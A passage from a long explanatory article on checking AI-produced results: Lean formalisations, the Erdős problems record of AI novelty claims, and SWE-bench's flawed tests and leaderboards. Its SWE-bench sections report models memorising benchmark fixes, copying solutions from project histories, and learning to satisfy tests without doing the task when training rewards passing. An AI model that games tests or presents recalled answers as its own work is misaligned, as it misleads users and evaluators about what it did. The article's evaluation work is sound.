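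Another group, Go Check Yourself, examined the text of the code without running it. *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026) covers 1,931 files and 327,902 lines and includes hashes for all six manuscripts. It also shows that OpenAI's comparator settings turn nanoda off. Anyone who runs comparator with those settings checks the proof with only the official kernel, a setup that would have accepted the false Collatz disproof. Turning nanoda on would be an easy improvement.

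As with the negated version of Fermat's Last Theorem, a missing condition in the formal statement could allow a worthless counterexample. 杨 states the conjecture for "closed" spaces, which are finite in extent and have no edge. The Lean definition that Go Check Yourself reproduces omits this condition. The omission is harmless because the Lean proof requires its exotic sphere to match the ordinary sphere under a continuous map with a continuous inverse, and any such space is closed.

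The auditors have yet to examine the definitions deeper in the proof. An error in a definition that appears only in the proof, not in the theorem's statement, can't make a sound kernel accept a false theorem. But it could mean that a lemma about "monopoles" in the code isn't about what mathematicians mean by monopoles, in which case the lemma wouldn't support the manuscripts.

The first expert reaction came from Kim Morrison, who now works on Lean. With Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich, Morrison defined the "lasagna modules" that the lead paper uses to tell the spheres apart. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, welcomes the result but points out that Lean has checked only the monopole route. Morrison jokes that the lasagna argument might be "nonsense" without a Lean proof, since that is how mathematics works in late 2026. Morrison knows the subject,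 but the piece is not a referee's report. According to Nature coverage cited by GeekRadar, other specialists had begun to examine the papers.

A formalisation can stay closer to its source text. In September, the group FrenzyMath published a Lean proof of the original, three-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. According to FrenzyMath's *Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026), the proof mainly follows a book of more than 500 pages by John Morgan and Gang Tian, and it passed both a Lean build and comparator. A sceptic can compare the code with the book, although "mainly" leaves room for departures like those in the Navier–Stokes proof.

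### Testing what a statement means

Problems with formal statements also occur outside famous conjectures. According to 梦晨's summary, Nielsen's paper on the Connes conjecture cites an audit that logged 4,833 findings in five widely used Lean benchmarks. They include statements with counterexamples, unsound axioms and "vacuous" theorems, all of which had passed Lean's checks. 梦晨 doesn't say how the auditors searched or how many statements they examined. One statement may also account for several findings, so the total can't be turned into an error rate.

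A theorem is vacuous if nothing satisfies its conditions. "Every prime number divisible by 4 is larger than a billion" is true because no prime is divisible by 4, and Lean will accept a proof of it. Proving that at least one object meets all the conditions rules this problem out. If nobody can find such an object, the theorem may be vacuous.

Testing small cases catches other mistakes. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 0 − 1 is 0. The statement that n − 1 is always less than n therefore fails at n = 0, even though it looks obviously right. Trying the first few values takes seconds. For a statement about groups, one can try the smallest groups.

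Definitions call for a slightly different test. The checker lists facts that must hold if the definition is right, and then proves them in Lean. These would suit the definitions in the Connes and Poincaré results:

| Definition | Facts to prove about it | Mistake this would expose |
|---|---|---|
| ICC | No group with a central element besides the identity is ICC | A definition that overlooks some elements |
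| Property (T) | Finite groups have it; the whole numbers under addition do not | A definition that every group satisfies, or none does |
| Smooth equivalence | Every smooth space is equivalent to itself | A definition so strict that the ordinary sphere would count as exotic |

Passing such tests doesn't prove that a definition is right, so someone who knows the subject still has to read it. Lean's public formalisation leaderboard keeps this reading manageable by favouring problems whose statements use mostly existing Mathlib definitions, plus perhaps a page of setup. Reviewers examine each new problem before it joins the benchmark, and comparator checks the solutions.

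Good notes save such readers a lot of time. The Lean entry for *Watanabe's disproof of the 4-dimensional Smale conjecture* cites the original paper and explains its odd wording. The usual statement needs a notion of closeness for smooth maps that Mathlib lacks, so the entry uses another form and points to a matching version of the true three-dimensional theorem. A reader can then judge that choice instead of guessing whether it was a mistake.

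A stronger test is for two people to write the formal statement separately and prove in Lean that the versions are equivalent. If the proof fails, they can look for a condition that one of them left out. If it succeeds, a mistake by only one of them is unlikely, but both may have misread the same ambiguous sentence. The second person should therefore work from the mathematics, not the first person's code. The same approach works for program specifications.

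None of these tests shows that a written proof is the one Lean checked. To show that, someone has to formalise the written proof itself, lemma by lemma, with each formal lemma as strong as the written one. Morrison has started to do this for the lasagna argument, with a public "blueprint" that breaks the proof into steps for people and their AI systems to fill in. Morrison is asking mathematicians who know the subject to correct the blueprint, because a mistake in it would carry over into the Lean code.

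## The Erdős problems: recording whether an AI result is correct and new

A correct Lean proof of the right statement may still prove something that a mathematician has already published. The longest-running public effort to sort new AI results from old ones is on a website that lists problems posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands of them before his death in 1996. Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, started the list in 2023 because he had trouble keeping track of which problems people had solved. By August 2026 it held 565 solved problems and 652 open ones, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026).

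"Open" on this site means that Bloom doesn't know of a solution, and he warns in a disclaimer that he may be unaware of relevant literature. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, quote a rule of thumb that "open" means at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution without finding one. The label is therefore weaker evidence that a problem is unsolved if the problem is obscure than if it is famous. Erdős wrote more than 1,000 papers, and the answer to a question in one of them may be a passing remark by someone who never saw the question. Marshall Hall disproved problem 707 in such a remark in 1947, decades before anyone posed it.

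### The October 2025 correction

On 12 October 2025, Sebastien Bubeck of OpenAI posted on X that GPT-5 Pro was "superhuman at literature search". He said it had "solved" problem 339 by finding that someone else had solved it 20 years earlier. His colleague Mark Sellke then reported that it had found existing solutions to ten more problems "listed as open" and partial progress on eleven others. Both posts were fair, but Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved Erdős problems", as eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* recounts.

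Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" in a reply that eWeek quotes. GPT-5 had found papers that he personally hadn't known about. Weil deleted the post, and Demis Hassabis, head of the rival laboratory Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing", according to Futurism's *Do the Math*.

Finding ten forgotten solutions was useful, and nobody said the solutions were wrong. The mistake was calling the problems "unsolved". A change from "open" to "solved" on the site doesn't imply a new theorem. Quanta Magazine counts 111 such changes between the start of 2024 and August 2025, and some of them only meant that someone had rediscovered or verified a proof that was already years old.

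### A public record of what AI did

The attention that followed led Terence Tao to set up a wiki of AI contributions to the Erdős problems, which other people can also add to and correct. It separates full solutions from partial ones, and both from cases where an AI found an existing solution or put a known proof into Lean. Keeping the Lean proofs separate is sensible, because formalising an old theorem makes us more certain of it but doesn't produce a new result.

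Entries have to be easy to change, because claims of novelty often turn out to be wrong. Early on Christmas Day 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a solution to problem 333 that he and his friend Liam Price had obtained from GPT-5.2. He believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved by itself before any human. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. Barreto conceded at once and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more thoroughly.

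Finding an older proof changes the category of an AI result, but it doesn't make the result wrong, and the AI's argument may still be new. People announced an AI solution to problem 281 as new, and then someone found an earlier solution. Feng and colleagues note that the AI had proved it differently. A record with a single column for "new" can't show that the AI found a new proof of a known theorem.

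### Gemini and 700 open problems

Between 2 and 9 December 2025, Feng and colleagues had already run Aletheia, a mathematics agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini model, on all 700 problems then listed as open. The team couldn't read that many answers, so it relied on the agent's own verifier, which checks proofs written in ordinary language. The verifier passed 212 answers. Mathematicians, most of them not specialists, then cut these to 27, accepting some risk of error to work faster, and specialists examined the 27 closely.

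| What remained at each stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems given to the agent | 700 |
| Answers that the AI verifier passed | 212 |
| Answers that people could grade definitely | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Answers correct in the sense that Erdős intended | 13 |
| Answers that still appeared to be new | 4 |

Of the 200 graded answers, all of which the verifier had passed, 137 (68.5%) were wrong. Nobody graded the 488 answers that the verifier discarded. Even if all of those were wrong, the verifier accepted 137 of 625 wrong answers, so its false-acceptance rate was at least about 22%, leaving aside the 12 answers that were too ambiguous to grade. The number of correct answers it discarded is unknown.

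Fifty of the 63 technically correct answers solved a question that Erdős hadn't meant to ask. Most often, a term had two legitimate meanings and Aletheia used the wrong one. The team hadn't given it the definitions on Bloom's site. In other cases, somebody had copied a problem incorrectly or left out a condition. For Problem 75, the site had accurately copied a 1995 paper in which Erdős misstated his own question, though he had stated it correctly elsewhere.

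The 13 answers that survived fall into four groups:

- In five cases Aletheia found a solution already in the literature.
- In four it apparently worked out a solution for itself, and people later found an older one.
- In two it was the first to answer one part of a problem.
- In two it gave the first known solution to the whole problem.

The last two groups make up the four apparently new results. The count was once nine, and it fell as the team searched further, again when they sent the solutions privately to outside experts, and again after they published. All of these reductions were due to earlier work found in the literature, not mathematical errors. Aletheia's counterexample for problem 397 turned out to be nearly the answer to a question from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper answers problem 1089, though the paper's authors seem not to have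 known that they were solving an Erdős problem.

Feng and colleagues found that this search took longer and was harder than checking the proofs. They also read the agent's logs to see whether it had copied the older solutions. The logs showed no direct copying, but a model can learn an argument in training and reproduce it later, which the team calls "subconscious plagiarism". I think this is the most awkward problem in the study, because even a complete log of the run can't rule it out.

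Grading was not fully objective either. Five mathematicians read Aletheia's original solution to problem 1051. Four accepted it, but the fifth objected to a step that the agent had justified by citing "standard comparison theorems". They still disagreed after discussing it, so the published paper uses the solution from another run. Barreto later formalised that problem's solution in Lean, which is a good way to settle this kind of dispute. Lean would have been much less help with the 50 misread questions or the search for older proofs.

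The team followed Tao's advice to publish the failures prominently. Without them, "13 open problems addressed" would have been true, but readers would not have known how much work went into finding the 13.

### A problem with a one-line answer

Problem 728 shows how a loosely worded question can let in a worthless answer. It concerns factorials, where n! means 1 × 2 × … × n. If a + b = n, then a! × b! always divides n!, because the quotient counts the ways to choose a objects out of n. The problem asks how far a + b can exceed n if one puts an extra factor on the right, so that

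a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!.

The site's version required a and b to be at least a small fixed fraction of n, and the excess a + b − n to be larger than a given multiple of log n. Setting a = n solves this trivially. Both sides equal n! × b!, so the division always works, and the excess is b, which can be as large as one likes. For example, with n = 6 and b = 3, both sides are 4,320.

Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 728*, a formal version of the question in Lean, notes that the website's wording made the problem trivial and adds the requirement that the excess also stay below a somewhat larger multiple of log n. This rules out the trick for large n, because b is at least a fixed fraction of n and eventually exceeds any multiple of log n. Real solutions look more like n = 6, a = 5, b = 3. Here 5! × 3! = 720 divides 6! × 2! = 1,440, and the excess of 2 is just above log 6, which is about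 1.8.

Barreto announced a Lean proof on 4 January 2026. GPT-5.2 Pro had supplied the argument, and Aristotle, a system from the startup Harmonic, had turned it into Lean. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes what followed. The proof settled one reading of the question, but it wasn't clear that Erdős had meant it that way. People on the forum agreed to count the proof as a partial result and worked out which version should count as the problem. Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to that version, and Aristotle produced the new Lean proof on 6 January. The user KoishiChan, who had a record of finding old solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved first, searched for one and found none.

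So the theorem was new, as far as anyone could tell. How new the proof was is a different matter, and one has to look inside it to judge:

1. Set n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, so that the excess is k. The condition then says that one binomial coefficient, "m + k choose k", divides another, "2m choose m".
2. By a theorem of Kummer, the number of times a prime p divides "2m choose m" is the number of carries when one adds m to itself in base p. For m = 3 in binary, 11 + 11 = 110 takes two carries, and "6 choose 3" is 20, which is divisible by 2 twice.
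3. For a typical m, about half the digits cause a carry. That is usually more than enough, unless one of the numbers from m + 1 to m + k happens to be divisible by an unusually high power of p.
4. Counting the values of m between M and 2M that fail for at least one prime gives fewer than the total when M is large. At least one m therefore works for every prime at once.

Carl Pomerance had used carries and the random-looking behaviour of digits on similar questions in 2015. When forum members wrote to him, he replied on 11 January that adapting his argument should give a similar result, using a lemma identical to one in the AI's proof. He then wrote it up and got a slightly stronger theorem than the one Sothanaphan had first drawn from the AI's argument. Barreto, also one of Feng's co-authors, stresses that the AI's argument closely follows earlier human ones.

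"Solved by AI, no earlier solution found" is a fair entry for problem 728 if it is dated. A single old paper would overturn this verdict, just as one failed test would reveal a bug in software that had passed its earlier tests. Searching databases is not enough to rule out earlier work. Pomerance could see within days how close the proof was to his own work, a connection that a keyword search for the theorem might never have found.

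### More claims than assessors

A few months later, Price, who says he can't verify the solutions he gets, put problem 1196 to GPT-5.4 Pro in a single prompt. The answer seemed to use a method new to problems of this kind, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*. Price and Barreto published a paper on it in May 2026 with Tao, Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford and others.

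After that success and the release of GPT-5.5, claims arrived faster than people could assess them. Tao reported nearly twenty full or partial solutions in the wiki's "pending assessment" category, which had previously held one or two at a time. The category usefully lets the editors log a claim without endorsing it, but people still have to do the assessing. Bloom complained to Quanta Magazine about papers of 100 to 200 pages in which an AI had generated, checked and written up the proof, and which no human had read or was going to read. By August, Tao had stepped away from the site's community to do other work.

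Claims from professional teams also needed checking. In May a second DeepMind team announced that its agent had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, working from statements already written in Lean. The proofs were in Lean too, so their correctness was hardly in doubt, but the count needed correcting. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) found that the nine belonged to seven problems, because some were separate parts or variants of the same one. Four of the seven were unambiguously solved. In another, the answer depended on what "density" meant. The agent had settled two of the three parts of problem 12 and only a variant of problem 138.

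*Erdős problems in the AI era* (Willems, 2026) reports that by 17 October 2026 the database that Bloom and Tao maintain with other contributors had 1,221 problems, of which 576 were resolved. In January it had 1,179 problems and 483 solutions. There were Lean solutions for 318 problems, so a computer couldn't recheck at least 258 of the resolved ones, which still depended on people having read the proof properly. This isn't a failing, since many of them are theorems that people have known for decades.

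Bloom's other response was to choose the problems in advance. FrontierMath Erdős is a benchmark of 68 problems that were open in August 2026. Bloom picked them for difficulty and interest, and Epoch AI, a research group, uses them to test models. A model has to prove or disprove a problem's statement in Lean within $300 and 72 hours, and the proof counts if comparator accepts it. The model has no internet access, only a snapshot of mathematics papers up to 2022. Of the five models in the first round, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the problems and the other four solved none.

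This arrangement avoids much of the trouble over novelty. Specialists have studied most of the 68 problems for decades, so a forgotten solution is unlikely. Bloom also chose one definite version of each vague problem. Epoch AI (2026) lists 17 of the 68 as solved since August, by people or AI, and notes that as of 29 October no model it had tested had training data recent enough to include any of those solutions. The method can't be extended to the whole site, though, because most Erdős problems aren't famous. Adamczewski and Bloom also admit that a solution to a famous problem may be a small change to known methods, which takes an expert time to recognise.

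### When the earlier work is unpublished

In mathematics, a dispute over whether a result is new usually ends when someone produces the old paper. A dispute in biology in September 2026 was harder to settle. Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents, searching DNA databases for 21 hours, had found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. The dispute was about who had found the system first, and how; nobody disputed that the sequences exist. The system's function was still unknown in early October, and determining it requires experiments.

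Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN (*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, October 2026) that Anthropic's discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work by the Copenhagen team. The team had shared that work with Claude. He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that the company had understated how much people guided the search. Anthropic responded in The New York Times (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, September 2026) that Claude does not train on user transcripts and that its biology team cannot see them.

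Both accounts could be true. Two groups that search the same public databases for the same kind of enzyme may find the same one, and people can steer a search without having seen anyone else's results. But the Copenhagen work wasn't in the literature, so Anthropic couldn't have found it with a literature search, and outsiders can't settle the matter by reading papers. Dated notes from Copenhagen could show who was first. To find out how independent the second discovery was, someone outside the company would need the prompts and logs of the 950 agents, and evidence of who could open the Copenhagen team's conversations with Claude.

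## SWE-bench: what passing the tests shows about a code change

Few programs come with a formal proof, so people usually judge an AI-written code change by running tests on it. The best-known benchmark of this kind, *SWE-bench* (Carlos Jimenez and colleagues, 2023), has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Claude 2, the best model at the time, solved 1.96% of them. By February 2026, the top score on a cleaned-up subset of 500 tasks was 80.9%. That month OpenAI, which had created the subset, stopped using it.

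### From bug report to verdict

Each task comes from a change that a project's maintainers, the people who decide what goes into its code, have already accepted. One example, which Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, discuss in detail, concerns Django, a toolkit for building websites:

1. The model receives the original request. Django should pass the database password to another program through an environment variable, a named piece of text that one program hands to another.
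2. It also receives the project's code as it stood before the human fix, but not the tests.
3. It writes a patch, which lists the lines to add and remove.
4. The benchmark applies the patch and runs two sets of tests. The first set failed before the human fix and passed after it. In this task, one test sets the password to "secret" and checks that "secret" arrives. The second set passed both before and after the fix, and should catch damage to the rest of the code.
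5. The patch counts as a solution only if every test passes.

The human fix converts the password to text before storing it in an environment variable, which can hold only text. Twenty-five AI patches omit this step, so a password stored as the number 12345 would cause an error. All 25 passed the tests because the test password, "secret", is already text.

It is debatable whether those patches are wrong. The request, as the paper summarises it, does not mention numeric passwords, and the stricter test uses the human fix as the standard. The same problem affects most of the figures below, since a test strict enough to catch a careless patch may also fail a patch for not doing something that nobody asked for.

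### Wrong patches that pass

The simplest way to look for wrong patches is to run all of a project's existing tests. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original human change touched. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) also ran the other tests on 877 passing patches from three AI tools, and 68 patches failed at least one of them.

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found a fault in the program that reads the test logs. In one Django task, the program recorded the remark "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test. Errors like this corrupted the lists of required tests for 271 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and allowed 79 wrong patches to pass.

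They also had GPT-4o write new tests, ran them on both the human fix and the AI patch, and examined by hand the cases where the results differed. One task asked for a plotting library to handle missing values when it fits a curve to pairs of numbers x and y. The original test had missing values in both lists. An AI patch from IBM removed the missing values from each list separately and stopped with an error if the lists then differed in length, so it failed when only x had a missing value.

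UTBoost reclassified 345 passing patches as wrong, 176 in the 300-task SWE-bench Lite and 169 in the 500-task SWE-bench Verified. This changed the rank of 18 of 44 entries on the Lite leaderboard and 11 of 45 on the Verified leaderboard. Scores changed little. The Verified leader, for example, fell from 55% to 53.6%, which tied it with the runner-up.

SWE-ABS, whose lead author also led UTBoost, searches harder. First, GPT-5 writes tests for code near the human fix that the existing tests never run. It then writes patches that look plausible but are wrong, finds the ones that still pass, and writes tests to reject them. The results on the 500 tasks were much worse for the AI tools:

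| Added check | Passing patches rejected | Average fall in score |
|---|---|---|
| The projects' other tests (Wang and colleagues) | 68 of 877 (7.8%) | 4.5 points |
| UTBoost's new tests, rerun for SWE-ABS | 105 of 11,041 (1.0%) | 0.7 points |
| SWE-ABS | 2,184 of 11,041 (19.8%) | 14.6 points |
| SWE-ABS without 53 doubtful tasks | 1,683 of 11,041 (15.2%) | 11.2 points |

SWE-ABS reviewed its own tests and found that those for 53 tasks required details of the human fix and could have rejected good alternatives. The third row uses corrected tests for these tasks, and the last row excludes the tasks. In both rows, well over a tenth of the passing patches fail.

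All 30 agents on the leaderboard changed rank under the corrected tests. The leader's score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it fell from first place to fifth. For someone using the leaderboard to choose between tools, the changes in rank matter more than the lower scores.

The 19.8% is the share of accepted patches that are wrong. The false-acceptance rate, the share of wrong patches that the tests accept, is higher. The 30 agents made 15,000 attempts, of which 3,959 failed the original tests. Even if all of those failures were wrong patches, the original tests accepted 2,184 of 6,143 wrong patches, or about 36%, assuming that SWE-ABS judged them correctly. As the base-rate formula predicts, most accepted patches are still right, because these agents usually produce correct ones.

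### Correct patches that fail, and remembered answers

OpenAI announced the 500-task subset in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). Many of the original tasks were vague or had tests that correct patches could fail, so software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three engineers on each. OpenAI kept the 500 that seemed sound. In a later analysis of the benchmark, Epoch AI estimated that only 5% to 10% of these were flawed.

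OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) is more pessimistic. The company audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not reliably solved in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each. It found serious problems in 59.4%:

- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on an implementation detail that the request didn't mention. For example, the tests for one task import a function called "get_annotation". A correct patch that gives the function another name fails before any test has run.
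- In 18.8%, the tests covered extra behaviour. One request concerns a function that solves equations such as x⁵ = 289 in arithmetic modulo 17. Since 289 is 17 × 17, x = 0 is a solution, but the function missed it. The human change fixed this and two other problems, and the tests check all three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because o3 had trouble with them, so the 59.4% flaw rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. OpenAI found flaws in 82 tasks, about 16% of the 500, and there may be more among the tasks it didn't audit. If no model could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be about 84%, not far above the 80.9% that models had reached.

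Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 of the nearly impossible tasks. The tests for one require a parameter called "edit_only", which the request doesn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning included a note that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI then tested whether GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had memorized parts of the benchmark. In some cases, all three could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the task. Gemini did so for one task when given only its identification number.

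When a test checks for a requirement the model wasn't given, a pass can be more suspicious than a failure, because the model may have seen the fix in training. The test results don't show whether it did or whether it worked out the fix itself.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark built in much the same way. The next day a LessWrong post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, described an audit of 100 of its tasks, done with Claude's help. The most common problem was that the tests barely checked the requested change. One test passed only if the code returned "false" when checking whether 3 "is not one of" the numbers 5, 3.14159 and 4, although the correct answer is "true".

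OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in July 2026, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, and five engineers reviewed each flagged task. They judged 249 tasks (34.1% of the 731) to be broken, while AI agents working with a researcher counted 200 (27.4%). OpenAI estimated that roughly 30% were broken and retracted its recommendation. The true share could be higher, because the engineers reviewed only the flagged tasks.

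*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that OpenAI published neither audit's verdicts on individual tasks. Outsiders therefore can't recalculate old scores without the tasks OpenAI considers broken, or dispute its judgement on any particular task. The research company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

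### Would a maintainer accept it?

A patch can pass every test and still be too messy or risky to use. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects in the benchmark reviewed 296 AI patches covering 95 tasks. By METR's counts, 265 had apparently passed the tests and 31 had failed. The patches came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

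The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches used as a control, which shows how much reviewers differ about code that was good enough in practice. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. On this scale, the models scored an average of 24 points lower than they did on the tests, and METR concludes that maintainers would refuse roughly half of the AI patches that pass.

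METR's other figures give a rough estimate of the unadjusted share. The models passed about 56% of the tasks, and the maintainers' acceptance rate was 35 points lower, at about 21%. The maintainers would therefore have accepted about 37% of the passing AI patches, compared with 68% of the human ones.

Maintainers gave three main reasons for refusing a patch: it didn't properly fix the problem, it broke other code, or it was poorly written, for instance because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. A poorly written patch may still fix the bug, so the number of refusals doesn't measure how many patches are wrong. GPT-5 did noticeably worse on code quality than the Claude models.

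METR acknowledges that the comparison with people is also a little unfair to the models. Each model had one attempt, while a human developer normally gets comments and tries again. Better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems. However, METR helped the models by telling maintainers to ignore missing tests, which they would normally ask for. Models have improved a great deal since Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the 37% is out of date as an estimate of what current models can do.

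METR also had maintainers look at the 31 patches that had failed the tests. These covered 27 tasks, and only one task had a patch that a maintainer would accept. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, but OpenAI had picked tasks because a strong model struggled with them. And with only 27 tasks in METR's sample, the true share of such tasks could easily be several times its 3.7%.

### Satisfying the test without doing the task

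A test only approximates what the user wants. If training rewards a model whenever its code passes, the model learns whatever makes code pass, which may not be what the user wants. Telling a model to "make the tests pass" can have a similar effect. Rewarding any proof that Lean accepts raises the same concern, but software tests are much easier to pass without doing the job than a proof checker is.

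Yu, Cao and colleagues connect the shallow fixes they found with training models to pass tests. Of the 100 patches they inspected that had passed the original tests but failed theirs, 35 handled the main case and missed others. It is unclear how many of the 35 resulted from that training, since people in a hurry also forget unusual cases. The models also couldn't have written code to fit the original tests unless they had memorized them, because SWE-bench keeps them hidden.

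The problem is worse when a task should leave a program's behaviour unchanged. If a company asks an agent to move an old program to newer technology, for example, tests of behaviour alone can't show that the move happened, because the old program passes them too. *SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks separately that the agent has made the requested change. It also runs a fixed set of tests and uses six independent coding agents to examine the result.

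### Tests written for the purpose

For most newer benchmarks, engineers write new tasks and base the tests on each task's stated requirements instead of reusing the tests that came with an old change. This avoids many hidden requirements. If nobody publishes the solutions, models can't have memorised them. DeepSWE, from the company Datacurve, has 113 such tasks in 91 projects, and Epoch AI notes that its hand-written checks test observable behaviour rather than one particular implementation.

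VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* gives error rates for the two benchmarks from Datacurve's own comparison:

| Benchmark | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 8.5% | 24% |
| DeepSWE | 0.3% | 1.1% |

Datacurve took 30 random tasks from each benchmark and ran ten model configurations on them, three times each. The difference is large enough to be convincing, but the exact figures warrant some caution because an AI model decided which patches were really correct, and Datacurve was comparing its own product with a rival's.

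*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate approach to the same problem. Engineers wrote 100 tasks for projects they knew well, each with a reference solution and a grader. The team accepts a grader only if it gives full marks to the reference solution and zero to both the untouched code and a patch that only adds a comment. For some tasks, the engineers also wrote patches to try to fool the grader. In 30 tasks the grader has to reject patches that cheat, and in 35 it has to accept a different correct solution.

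For the other 65 tasks, nobody has checked the grader against a second correct solution. A senior engineer reviewed every task, but some of these graders could still have SWE-bench's old fault of accepting only one particular implementation. The checks also don't measure the graders' error rate on new patches.

Patches can earn partial credit, but one that earns 85% of the marks might receive only 60% if it lacks something essential. In 14 tasks, a patch scores zero if it breaks a basic rule, such as the ban on altering the project's own tests. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 67.3%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 63.7%, but the difference is not statistically significant.

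Only 24 of the 100 tasks are public. Keeping the rest private makes it harder for models to learn the answers, but it also prevents outsiders from finding faulty graders like those they found in SWE-bench. With companies' internal benchmarks, outsiders can't check any of the tasks. Ganhotra gives the example of "Expert-SWE (Internal)", on which OpenAI reported a score of 73.1% for GPT-5.5 without disclosing the tasks or how it had vetted them.

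Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* uses an AI agent to write tests that fit each submission, following recipes from experts. A correct patch shouldn't fail just because a function in it has an unexpected name. However, anyone relying on the results must also trust the agent's judgement, and two submissions may be given different tests.

### Random inputs and comparisons

People who choose test cases by hand tend to forget the same unusual ones as the programmer. In randomised testing, a computer generates the inputs instead. The leap-year function from the first section, which accepts every year divisible by 4, is wrong for three years in every 400, so a single random year has a 0.75% chance of exposing the bug. The chance that 1,000 random years all miss it is 0.9925¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.05%. But if a bug appears for only one of four billion possible inputs, 1,000 random tries will almost certainly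 miss it.

Random inputs are useful only if there is a way to check the outputs. Differential testing checks them by running two programs on the same input and comparing the results. ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, applies this method to whole programs. According to Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, an agent can run an existing program but not read its code, and must write a new one that behaves the same way. AI writes the tests, and each must pass on the original and fail on a dummy program.

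For code changes, the human fix can serve as the second program to compare against. Wang and colleagues had a small AI model write tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other, and ran each test 20 times per patch to remove unreliable ones. One test exposed a fault in an AI patch for the algebra program SymPy, which had been wrongly reporting imaginary coordinates. The patch skipped the check for them in certain cases, so SymPy accepted a point that did have an imaginary coordinate.

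Of the passing patches, 29.6% behaved differently from the human fix. Such patches can still be correct, so the researchers examined 77 of them by hand. They found 22 clearly wrong and 4 correct, and couldn't decide about the other 51. From this they estimate that about 11% of all passing patches are wrong. Much of the uncertainty comes from vague requests, which testing can't clarify.

### Reading a sample

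When tests leave such doubts, someone has to read the code. Reading all of it is rarely practical, but a reviewer can read a random sample and estimate how many of the passing patches are wrong. If the reviewer reads 50 and finds 10 wrong, the best estimate is that 20% of all passing patches are wrong, with a 95% confidence interval from about 10% to 34%. Reading 200 and finding 40 wrong narrows the interval to about 15% to 26%. The sample has to be random, and OpenAI's 138 tasks were not chosen at random.

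Reviewers also make mistakes, so a sample should include some patches whose quality is already known, such as METR's 47 human-written ones. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard score to be published with information such as what reviewers removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the benchmark's makers did about leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner part of the benchmark.

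## AI-built programs that outsiders compiled and ran

SWE-bench grades small changes to existing programs. When a company announces that its AI has written a whole program, there is usually no ready-made grader, and the quickest test is to download the code, compile it and run it. Outsiders did this within days of three announcements: faster code for graphics processors, a web browser and a C compiler. The models are now old, so these cases are better evidence of how to check such claims than of what AI can build today.

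### Sakana's faster graphics code

In February 2025 the Japanese startup Sakana AI presented a system for rewriting CUDA kernels, the small routines that do a neural network's arithmetic on Nvidia's graphics processors. These are unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant. In *The AI CUDA Engineer*, Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) describe how language models translate operations from PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, into CUDA code and then optimise that code. Import AI (2025) quotes the headline result as "speedups as high as 10—100x" over PyTorch's own versions.

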